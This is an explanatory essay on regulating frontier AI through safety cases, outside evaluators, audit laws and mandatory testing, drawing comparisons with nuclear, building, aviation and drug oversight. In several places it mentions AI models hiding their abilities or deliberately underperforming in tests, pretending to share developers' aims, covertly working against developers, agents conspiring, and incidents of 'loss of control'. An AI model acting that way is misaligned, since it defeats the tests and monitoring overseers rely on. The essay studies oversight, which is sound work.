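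The first full risk assessment of American reactors, published in 1975, estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Reviewers found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979, two months before the Three Mile Island accident. Yet the study had identified small leaks and operator errors as major dangers, and both contributed to that accident. An AI developer might likewise use a fault tree to learn where its safeguards share a weakness, even if the tree's overall probability estimate is unreliable.

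In a 2023 World Economic Forum podcast, Russell called difficulty "a pretty lame excuse" for failing to prevent a model's bad answers. He said nobody would accept it from a nuclear operator who found it hard to stop the plant exploding. The same reasoning applies to developers who say that calculating a risk is too hard. If they cannot show that a system meets the limit, they should not be allowed to release it.

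This is consistent with his view of the burden of proof, but it means the exact limit matters little. A developer who can't show that the risk is below one in a million can't show that it is below one in a billion either, so both limits would keep the same systems off the market. A numerical limit also requires a clearly defined event, and Russell himself considers "safe" hard to define for AI. Numerical limits would be more useful for frequent, well-defined harms, such as wrong dosage advice from a medical chatbot, because a company can run enough tests to check whether it complies.

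### A safety case in one chain

Regulators also want to know why they should believe a risk estimate, and a safety case sets out the reasons. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries in Britain and abroad have since adopted them.

One chain in a safety case for a chatbot might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chatbot does not give people without scientific training significant help in making a dangerous pathogen. |
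| Argument | If novices do no better with the model than with an internet search, even when its safeguards are off, the released version will not help them either. |
| Evidence | In a trial of harmless laboratory tasks, 8 of 100 novices succeeded with the model and 7 of 100 with a search engine. |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 percentage points worse to 8 better, so the model could have doubled the novices' success rate without the trial detecting it. The argument also depends on other claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the harmless tasks are as hard as the dangerous ones, that the volunteers tried as hard as a terrorist would, that the model didn't hide its abilities, and that the company released the version it tested.

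Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, have developed a stricter method called Assurance 2.0. It separates measurements, here the results of a trial, from the useful claim they are meant to support about the chatbot. A theory has to connect the two, and Bloomfield and Rushby think AI evaluation mostly lacks such theories. Whoever writes a case must also list defeaters, which are specific reasons it might be wrong, and either refute each one or openly accept the remaining risk. In the example, one defeater might be that users will soon connect the chatbot to software for designing proteins, which the trial left out.

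The method guards against people's desire to believe their own safety case. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long, and had missed dangers that a careful analysis would have revealed.

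### Safety cases for frontier AI

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed that AI developers justify their deployment decisions in this way. They described four kinds of argument:

- Inability: the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe.
- Control: the safeguards would stop it if it tried.
- Trustworthiness: it would behave well even though it could cause one.
- Deference: a trustworthy AI adviser judges it to be safe.

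*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explained how companies and governments could use safety cases and considered a wider range of harms. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic the same year. Its researchers have since written a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities and helped sketch a safety case based on control.

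Inability is the easiest of these arguments to test, but developers can no longer use it as models improve. After the break-ins of 2026, the makers of the strongest models could hardly use the hacking template. They would have to argue from control or trustworthiness, where the evidence is weaker and Shlegeris's objection about adversaries inside the system applies.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that AI developers start in the wrong place. In traditional engineering, a team first describes the system's surroundings, identifies the hazards and checks that its safety requirements deal with all of them. It then verifies that the system meets those requirements. They say that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification. The failures they know of came from requirements that overlooked a hazard. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the requirements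 did not address the danger of a fault in a single sensor.

This finding is awkward for people who want AI safety to rest on testing before release, because a test can only check for hazards that somebody has listed. Bloomfield and Rushby found no discussion of guards or independent layers in the company and national frameworks they examined, only weak methods such as red teaming, followed by adjustments to the model itself. They compare this to a fox guarding a henhouse. They want developers to study ordinary uses as well as worst cases, because a minor harm can become intolerable when a system repeats it on a vast scale. They accept that the early steps are hard for a general-purpose model, whose maker doesn't know where customers will use it.

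*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a related criticism of Clymer, Buhl and the institute's work. Safety engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system's retirement, while most of the AI proposals concentrate on the decision to deploy. The paper says that an aircraft is safe to fly because of choices engineers made throughout its development, not because the test planes didn't crash. It also finds faults in how the safety cases are constructed. In the hacking template, for instance, evidence directly supports a claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without an argument to connect them.

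Their most damaging point is that AI researchers recommend safety cases because safety cases have worked in nuclear power and aviation, but that record doesn't support the recommendation if developers leave out the practices used there. The result may be "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision somebody has already made. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has a similar worry about how safety cases affect people's thinking, and would prefer developers to concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development.

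They illustrate this with a case whose top claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Supporting claims state that the developer has controlled two hazards. The first is that the model helps with weapons of mass destruction, and the second is that it only pretends to share its developers' aims. Each supporting claim has its own support from training, deployment and later monitoring. To control the weapons hazard, a developer would remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse, check users' identities and monitor the model's answers.

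The structure is better than a single test before release, but the results are placeholders, such as an "X%" fall in harmful answers. Unlike aircraft designers, who can predict how much strength a thicker spar adds to a wing, AI developers can't yet predict how much safer a model will be if they filter its training data. They would therefore have to fill in most of the placeholders by testing the finished model.

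In September 2026 OpenAI took the position that safety cases should precede further frontier training. That would meet part of the criticism, since a developer would have to argue for safety before the model existed. But the developer would have no model to evaluate yet, and evaluations are the evidence developers know best how to produce. It would have to argue from smaller models, forecasts of the new model's capabilities and the strength of the systems that will contain it. Nuclear regulators have long dealt with a similar gap. Under the traditional American procedure, an applicant submits a preliminary safety analysis to get permission to build a reactor, and a final one, with the details of the finished design, before it may load the fuel.

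## Who inspects and who is responsible

Ordinary buildings also go through a series of permissions, with less analysis and more inspection than a reactor. Between the first permission and the last, several people check the project for different kinds of mistakes.

### From permit to certificate

Most American states and cities base their rules on the International Building Code, a model text that an association of building officials and industry members revises every three years. A new building usually goes through these steps:

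| Step | What it catches | Who usually answers for a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Building code | Dangers known from earlier failures | Nobody directly, though the code's authors may change the rule |
| Permit, after officials check the plans | Designs that break the code | The designer |
| Signature and seal of a licensed engineer | Errors in the calculations | The engineer, who can lose the licence and face a lawsuit |
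| Inspections during construction | Work that departs from the plans, before concrete or plaster hides it | The builder |
| Certificate of occupancy | Unfinished safety work, or a use the building does not suit | An owner who opens without one |

Officials can refuse the permit or the certificate, and can order work to stop in between.

An engineer who seals a design can lose their livelihood if it is unsafe. In July 1981 two suspended walkways fell in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had proposed hanging the lower walkway from the upper one, instead of both from the same rods. The change doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections, and the engineers approved it without calculating the effect. Missouri revoked the licences of two of them.

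Authorities carry much less liability. Many American states shield cities from claims over careless inspections, on the reasoning that inspectors owe their duty to the public at large. In England, the House of Lords ruled in 1990 that Brentwood council did not have to compensate a homeowner for the lost value of a house whose defective foundation the council had approved. Official approval therefore leaves the designer and builder responsible. On the same principle, an AI developer whose model had passed a government test would still be responsible for harm the model caused.

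The International Building Code also requires the owner, not the contractor, to hire the inspector for specialised work such as structural welding, and the building official must approve the choice. Owners have their own reasons to want sound welds. An AI developer is designer, contractor and owner at once, so this rule has no direct equivalent in AI unless a government or a large customer hires the inspector.

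### What the Grenfell inquiry found

In June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The public inquiry's final report, from September 2024, found that companies selling cladding and insulation had manipulated fire tests and misled their customers for years.

Arconic, which made the cladding panels, knew from its own tests that they burned much more fiercely when folded into box-like cassettes than when riveted flat, and kept this from the body that certified them. Celotex added fire-resistant boards to the rig used to test its insulation, then left them out of its description of the test. The Grenfell Tower inquiry found that the Building Research Establishment, the laboratory that ran the test, was complicit. Kingspan relied on a single 2005 test of one particular wall to sell its insulation for tall buildings in general, and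 continued to do so after it had changed the product and after later tests had gone disastrously.

The organisations responsible for checking building products and building work had reasons to be lenient. The British Board of Agrément, which certified building products, needed to attract and keep manufacturers as customers. The National House Building Council, a private body that also did building control, was unwilling to upset the builders who paid it. Council inspectors competed with private ones for work, and the Grenfell inquiry saw a similar conflict of interest there. A council's own department failed to check properly whether the Grenfell refurbishment met the regulations. The firms that chose the cladding each assumed that somebody else was responsible for its safety.

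Making inspectors public employees is therefore only a partial remedy. The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator, and an independent panel to consider whether anyone with a commercial interest should do building control. It also said manufacturers should give the regulator a product's full testing history, including failed tests.

### When a developer chooses its testers

Nobody has shown that an AI developer rigged an outside test as Celotex did, but the version tested could still differ from the version released without any dishonesty. Kingspan's certificate rested on an earlier version of its product, and outside testers of AI often receive an early checkpoint, a version of the model saved before training has finished. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4 before its release, as saying that it could not reliably judge the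 model's risky abilities until it had tested the final version and done its own fine-tuning. OpenAI later said in its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had received both early checkpoints of its o3 model and the final launch candidates.

The conflict of interest is easier to document. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an October 2026 Reuters story in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Both publicly promised evaluators editorial freedom in September, but on 5 October they were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. The companies' worry about trade secrets is reasonable, because details of how a company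 trained a model are valuable to its rivals. But an evaluator may need those same details to explain a risk.

Payment is a weaker form of the same pressure. METR publishes its own findings but has also taken free computing credits from the companies it evaluates (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. An evaluator with that much money can more easily refuse a developer's terms if the money comes from elsewhere, but it still can't work without access, which only the developer can grant.

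The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how this dependence affects honest investigators. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. According to The Indian Express, they then changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, while OpenAI redacted non-public information. They stood by their conclusions and said that nothing else they considered important had been removed. They also admitted that they took into account the risk of deterring other developers from inviting investigators in when they drafted the report. The Board of Agrément similarly had to worry about losing customers.

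More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter asking that evaluators have control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Applied to AI, the Grenfell recommendation on testing histories would also require developers to list every outside test they commission, with the exact model version, the safeguards switched on and the result. This would prevent them from disclosing only the favorable results.

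### Insurers, peers and licences

A test can be reliable even when the manufacturer pays for it. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) charges the manufacturers whose products it tests, as the Board of Agrément did, but it also served the insurers who backed it from 1894. They paid for the fires that bad wiring caused, so they lost money if UL's label was worthless, and they had plenty of fires to learn from. UL's inspectors still visit factories, often without warning, to check that the products match the sample UL tested, which is the check that Kingspan's customers needed.

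AI insurers could fill this role for frequent, moderate harms, such as a customer-service agent issuing refunds it shouldn't. They would soon learn which safeguards reduce claims, but they would have no claims to study for a rare catastrophe.

In the Los Angeles Times in September 2026, David Victor recommended an AI version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which runs the peer inspections nuclear companies began after Three Mile Island. Victor, who sits on INPO's advisory board, thinks it succeeded because the industry supplied its best people and because the institute concentrated on learning about risks, leaving binding rules and penalties to others. He also thinks reviewers who don't know what to look for can be worse than having no reviewers.

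INPO could be gentle partly because other organisations could penalise plant owners. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut a plant, as it did with Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators had been asleep on duty. INPO's own severe criticism then helped push out the owner's top managers. The reactor owners' mutual insurer also requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, which encourages candour among members but means the public must trust the results without seeing the reports.

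Victor thinks AI is far from meeting these conditions. Companies won't want to lend key staff or show rivals their methods, so he suggests hiring from the many engineers who worry about keeping AI under control. He doubts that any incident so far has frightened the companies enough, and thinks the government can no longer credibly threaten to intervene. The second problem is more damaging, because he says fear of a regulator is part of what makes self-regulation work in other industries. Unlike frontier AI companies, nuclear utilities could also teach each other how to run a pump safely without losing sales. Some mutual inspection may still be possible. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that these fierce rivals came close to an agreement.

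In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Chinmayi Sharma (2025) proposes making individual engineers responsible by requiring a licence to build commercial AI products. Engineers would need standardised training and proof of competence. They would also have to follow technical and ethical standards set by their profession, and could lose their livelihood for falling short. Sharma opens with the hundreds of AI tools that developers built for hospitals early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some within four weeks. Reviewers judged none ready for use on patients, although hospitals were already using some. The reviewers found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested the tools, which would count as malpractice under Sharma's scheme.

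The example is well chosen because competent people already knew that those were errors. Malpractice law compares an engineer's conduct with what a competent colleague would have done, but much of frontier safety has no settled standard for that comparison. Licensing might stop a company from testing a medical model on the data used to train it, but it would not produce a method for keeping 1,200 agents from conspiring.

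A structural engineer's licence also has force because a project cannot proceed without the engineer's seal. A government would need a similar rule for AI, designating someone who must sign before a model is released. Hundreds of people contribute to a frontier model, and it is not obvious who could honestly sign for all of it. Few software engineers have sought licences so far. The body that writes America's engineering exams dropped its software exam in 2019, after only 81 people had sat it in six years. Few employers or laws had required the exam. A legal requirement would increase demand, but the profession would be starting almost from nothing.

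### Who tests frontier models now

The bodies that currently test frontier models before or after release have quite different access, but none has the power to stop a release.

| Tester | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Models before release, if the developer agrees | Government body |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | Models from five developers, by voluntary agreement | Government body with close ties to industry |
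| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's | Anthropic chose it, but cannot veto its reports |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, data and staff, for four months | Publishes, subject to OpenAI's redactions |

The British institute is publicly funded, so it doesn't depend on developers for money, but no law requires companies to give it access. The American centre, CAISI, is in a similar position. Hatheway reports that in May 2026 it reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. She does not consider it independent, noting that it concentrates on national security and calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. In June, President Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give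 the government access to models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts proposed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, made Anthropic suspend Fable 5, but only after the model was on sale.

Embedded evaluators are the newest arrangement. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to let outsiders work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic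 Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic may require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

This is much closer access than METR had during its six days at OpenAI. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares it to banking, where regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks. The access is similar, but a bank does not choose its examiners or negotiate what they may see, and regulators can order it to change its practices. If METR's people discovered a serious danger just before a release, they would have no power to prevent the release and could only warn the company and then the public.

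OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI debug training runs and will write mainly for the company's researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than an inspector's.

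The fourth, Apollo Research, has a team of six that will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitoring system was down for a week. If the logs are ambiguous and OpenAI declines to confirm the remark, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

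Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary assessments but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had pledged. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessment teams and selects the employees they may speak to. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support the objection. Builders don't choose which rooms a building inspector may enter. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports one useful protection, OpenAI's agreement to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Readers will at least learn how the assessments were restricted, while buyers of Celotex's insulation could not learn the limits of its testing.

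### Audit laws and the December deadline

State legislators have begun to put outside checks into law. California's SB 53, from 2025, lets frontier developers design their own risk management but requires them to disclose it, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The Illinois measure, SB 315, adds outside auditors. Such an audit mainly checks whether a company followed its safety framework. How much it reveals depends on the auditor's access to internal records and on who chooses the auditor. The company does not need the auditor's approval to release a model, as it would under a permit system.

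Two other California measures deal with auditors. As first proposed in 2025, SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. Certifiers would therefore get only the access that a developer accepted in exchange for that protection. They could withhold or withdraw a certificate but could not stop a release. The legal protection might persuade developers to submit to strict examination, as insurers' demands once persuaded makers of electrical goods. But if several certifiers compete for the same few developers, the most lenient may win the business. The Grenfell inquiry found the same conflict of interest in British building control.

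AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. This might make auditors more careful about their independence, but it would not give them new access or a veto. The requirement is closer to licensing inspectors than to licensing engineers, and might be easier to start with because there are far fewer auditors than engineers.

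The federal government has asked for auditors without passing a law. On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it sets up no common auditor or testing method.

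CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies that signed the accord had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same day, they are to announce a process for internal controls that stop models from getting into other people's systems in unexpected ways. They have until 31 January 2027 to put their own minimum standards for those controls in place. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there is an agreed minimum to audit against, as if an inspector checked a building before there was a building code.

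Under the accord, the auditor's access and independence depend on its contract with the company that pays it. The accord gives the auditor no power over releases, and the auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's own board. For *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked 16 companies in late 2024 whether they would keep the earlier voluntary safety pledges they had made to the Biden administration, and only some explicitly said they would.

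Courts may decide who is responsible before any auditor has reported. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro. If the state wins, developers will have a stronger reason to find dangers early. They may also become warier of what outside evaluators write down, since a plaintiff could use it against them.

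## The argument for mandatory testing

No outside evaluator can stop the release of a frontier model in the United States. Supporters of mandatory testing want a public authority to have that power, and many of them argue for it by comparison with buildings. Their argument is roughly this:

1. A structure that could kill people who had no say in its design needs an authority's approval before anyone uses it.
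2. An advanced AI model could also kill people who had no say in its design.
3. Therefore an advanced AI model should need an authority's approval before anyone uses it.

The conclusion doesn't follow yet, because the first premise covers only structures. Widening it to every product that can kill strangers would make it false. Cars kill tens of thousands of people a year in the United States, but no American authority approves a new model before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal standards, and the government tests some cars afterwards and can order a recall.

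Supporters have to explain why the law should treat AI like a building rather than a car. Their best argument is that recalls work when a defect causes a few crashes at a time, but a collapsing tower can kill many occupants at once, and a developer cannot recall a model after publishing its parameters. This argument applies to the largest dangers of AI, but hardly to a chatbot that gives bad tax advice.

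### The missing premise

The argument also assumes that some test can separate safe models from unsafe ones. Supporters rarely state this premise, but without such a test an authority would have no basis for approving a model.

Suppose developers submit 100 models for approval and 10 of them are unsafe. The effect of mandatory testing depends on how many of those 10 the test catches and how many of the 90 safe models it wrongly fails.

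| Test | Unsafe models blocked | Safe models blocked | Unsafe share of approved models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of unsafe models, fails 10% of safe ones | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 2.4% |
| Catches 20% of unsafe models, fails 10% of safe ones | 2 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 9.0% |
| Fails 10% of both | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 10% |

A model that passes the last test is just as likely to be unsafe as an untested one. The middle test is poor, but it could still justify a mandate. It blocks two unsafe models and nine safe ones, so, leaving aside the cost of testing, it is worth having if an unsafe model does more than 4.5 times as much harm as a safe one does good. That condition is easy to meet for a model that might help to start an epidemic.

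Government approval can also make customers less careful. If each of the eight unsafe models that got through then does a quarter more harm, the middle test prevents no harm overall. The calculation also treats all unsafe models as equally easy to catch, but a model that deliberately underperforms in tests may be both the most dangerous and the most likely to pass.

Tests may also get worse as the stakes rise. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* quotes Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers. Purser says that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that their behavior is getting harder to explain.

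### If no test is good enough

A lack of good tests is no evidence that the models are safe, so the premise being false is not enough to show that there should be no mandate. Someone who rejects the premise can draw at least two other conclusions.

A second conclusion is that the law should require developers to run tests and hand over the results, without requiring anyone to set a pass mark. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 largely took this approach. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have had to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release. The department would then have used what it learned to plan permanent oversight. Foundation engineers similarly load a spare pile to failure to find out how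 the ground behaves. Officials would learn which AI test results predict problems, but only after some had occurred.

The third conclusion is that nobody should release such models. Russell accepts this for any system whose makers cannot prove that it will stay within his red lines. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence. Their definition, as reported in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" and systems able to dominate humans. Even under a ban, officials would have to measure a model's abilities to decide whether the definition covers it. A model that hid its abilities could escape the ban just as it could pass an approval test.

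The premise is partly true, and how far it holds depends on the danger. One successful break-in shows that a model can break into computers, so a test can give officials good grounds for blocking it. A test with no break-in is much weaker evidence that the model can't. A law could account for this by letting officials block a model after a bad result without requiring them to certify any model as safe.

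### Florida, Turkey and Britain

Florida's building code is some of the best evidence that a safety mandate can work. When Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami in August 1992, the area had one of the strictest codes in the country, but local inspectors had enforced it poorly. Insurers later attributed about a quarter of their losses to shoddy work and code violations. In 2002 Florida replaced its local codes with a statewide one, with tougher rules for the two counties around Miami and Fort Lauderdale.

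*Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Simmons, Czajkowski and Done, 2018) used insured losses from 2001 to 2010 to estimate that the code had reduced windstorm losses by as much as 72% and saved about six dollars for every dollar it added to construction costs. The Institute for Business & Home Safety, an insurers' research body, studied claims after Hurricane Charley in 2004. It found that owners of houses built after local standards rose in 1996 made 60% fewer claims, and their claims were 42% smaller, so the average loss was about 77% lower. Part of that difference is probably because newer houses survive storms better regardless of the standards.

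Turkey also had modern earthquake codes, but more than 53,000 people died there in the earthquakes of February 2023. Governments had repeatedly let owners pay a fee to legalise buildings that broke the rules. An official of Turkey's chamber of city planners told the BBC that up to 75,000 buildings in the affected area had received such amnesties. Weak enforcement doesn't explain every collapse, because some buildings were older than the codes and in places the shaking exceeded what engineers had designed for. The mayor of Erzin, a town where no buildings collapsed, credited his refusal to allow illegal construction, but the town also stands on firmer ground than its neighbours.

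The pattern extends beyond Turkey. In *Corruption kills* (2011), the seismologists Nicholas Ambraseys and Roger Bilham calculated that 83% of deaths from building collapse in earthquakes over the previous 30 years occurred in countries that were more corrupt than their income would predict.

England's mandatory safety approvals for residential towers have suffered long delays. Under the Building Safety Act 2022, passed after the Grenfell Tower fire, builders need a national regulator's approval before they start work on a residential tower of at least 18 metres or seven storeys, and again before anyone moves in. The regulator is supposed to decide on a new tower within 12 weeks, but in 2025 its decisions typically took more than 30. Many applications failed to show how the building would meet the regulations, and developers complained that the regulator had not explained what it wanted to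 see. The delays also held up the removal of dangerous cladding from existing towers, which needs approval too.

These cases mostly support mandates backed by a good standard and capable inspectors. Florida's officials knew which measures worked, such as metal straps that hold a roof to its walls, and researchers had plenty of losses to measure after several hurricanes in the next few years. An AI regulator has fewer proven measures to require. It could collect evidence, as Florida did, on frequent harms such as bad medical advice, but it might never learn whether its rule had helped against a catastrophe that has never happened.

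Britain's experience is the more direct warning for AI. British building developers at least had regulations to meet, whereas AI developers would be applying for approval under standards that officials had only just written. MeriTalk reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants compulsory government reviews, also thinks private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to take the government's place. If he is right, Congress would have to fund many more government testers before making their approval compulsory.

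### Drugs, aircraft and cars

Supporters of mandatory AI testing disagree about which industry to copy, and each industry suggests different rules. Geoffrey Hinton and Gary Marcus have compared AI with drugs, and Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, has compared it with aviation.

| Comparison | Before use | Afterwards | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Permit, staged inspections and a certificate | New approval for a change of use | Checks during training, then approval for a stated use |
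| Drugs | Trials on growing numbers of people, then approval for stated conditions | Reports of side effects, and withdrawal if necessary | Release in stages, with a control group |
| Aircraft | Approval of the design, then of each aircraft | Incident reports, independent crash investigations and grounding | Approval of the model, and an investigator who can demand a developer's records |
| Cars in the US | The manufacturer's own certificate | Government tests and recalls | Testing by the developer against public standards, and recalls |

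Drugs are the closest match to AI in opacity, because regulators can approve a drug without knowing exactly how it works. They rely on trials that compare patients who receive the drug with patients who don't. But if none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the 3/n rule only shows that fewer than about 1 patient in 1,000 will suffer it. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after approval. They also approve a drug for particular conditions, whereas a general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses.

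Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined this comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), named after the US Food and Drug Administration. Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA. They define approval regulation as a government licence that depends at least partly on experiments the law requires. They found several places where it fits frontier AI poorly:

- A drug is a fixed substance, but developers keep changing a model and the tools around it, so it is hard to define what the regulator has approved.
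- Regulators can't assign probabilities to harms that nobody has seen.
- Harm may spread from one system or user to others, while most drugs harm only the patient who takes them.
- Several companies may train, adapt and deploy one model, so a single applicant may not control everything that matters.

Carpenter and Ezell don't reject approval on these grounds. They think governments could learn from lighter regulation and better tests before attempting it. This is reasonable if there is time, but many supporters of a mandate say there isn't.

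Aviation offers the most useful lessons on what to do after an accident. American crash investigators work for a separate agency from the one that certifies aircraft, so they can criticise its decisions. METR and Redwood Research had no such official role when they investigated the Hugging Face attack, and they relied on OpenAI to provide transcripts. Aviation also shows how approval can weaken. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, American regulators had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees.

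The choice of comparison can affect policy. Matthijs Maas (2023) collected 55 analogies for AI in *AI is Like…* and reviewed cases in which the choice of analogy influenced the regulation of the internet and AI. His report is a literature survey, so it doesn't measure how large the effect is. Psychological experiments have had conflicting results. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that people who read a description of crime as a "beast" favoured more policing than people who read a description of it as a "virus". Steen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 and found no such effect.

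### Whether Washington already requires approval

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. In the opening section of the order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he refuses to hold back innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The order directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme. Officials will use classified tests of hacking ability to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model", according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* says the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision. Developers may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators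 of critical infrastructure.

A new bill would require approval before models are released, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as "in effect formalizing" the administration's current approach. That description seems to conflict with section 3(c) of Trump's AI cybersecurity order, under which nothing in the scheme authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models (quoted in Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026).

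The order describes the law correctly. A developer in the United States can legally release a model without asking permission, which a licensing system would prohibit. Anthropic released Fable 5 this way in June.

Hashim and colleagues do have a point about the government's power. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, export controls forced Anthropic to halt access to two models on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order. Section 3(c) didn't prevent this because it limits only what the voluntary scheme authorises, not what other laws allow. After that, a developer may well decide to show officials its next model before releasing it. It would then be seeking approval out of prudence, without a published standard to meet or a right to an answer.

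In practice, the federal government therefore comes closer to vetoing AI systems after release than to approving them beforehand. Representative Ted Lieu has proposed a bill requiring developers to keep a way of shutting their systems down. He considers even the existing veto makeshift, and his office said in a statement that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models.

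Supporters of a mandate also think voluntary testing will not last. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Senator Adam Schiff of California describes a collective action problem, in which a company that slows down for safety loses ground to rivals that don't. A law would bind every developer in the country at once, though not those abroad. Large spending commitments also make it harder for a company to afford a long voluntary pause. The opinion piece in Common Dreams cites reports that Anthropic has promised at least $518 billion for computing over the next decade, about 80% of which it cannot cancel.

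### Who has to prove what

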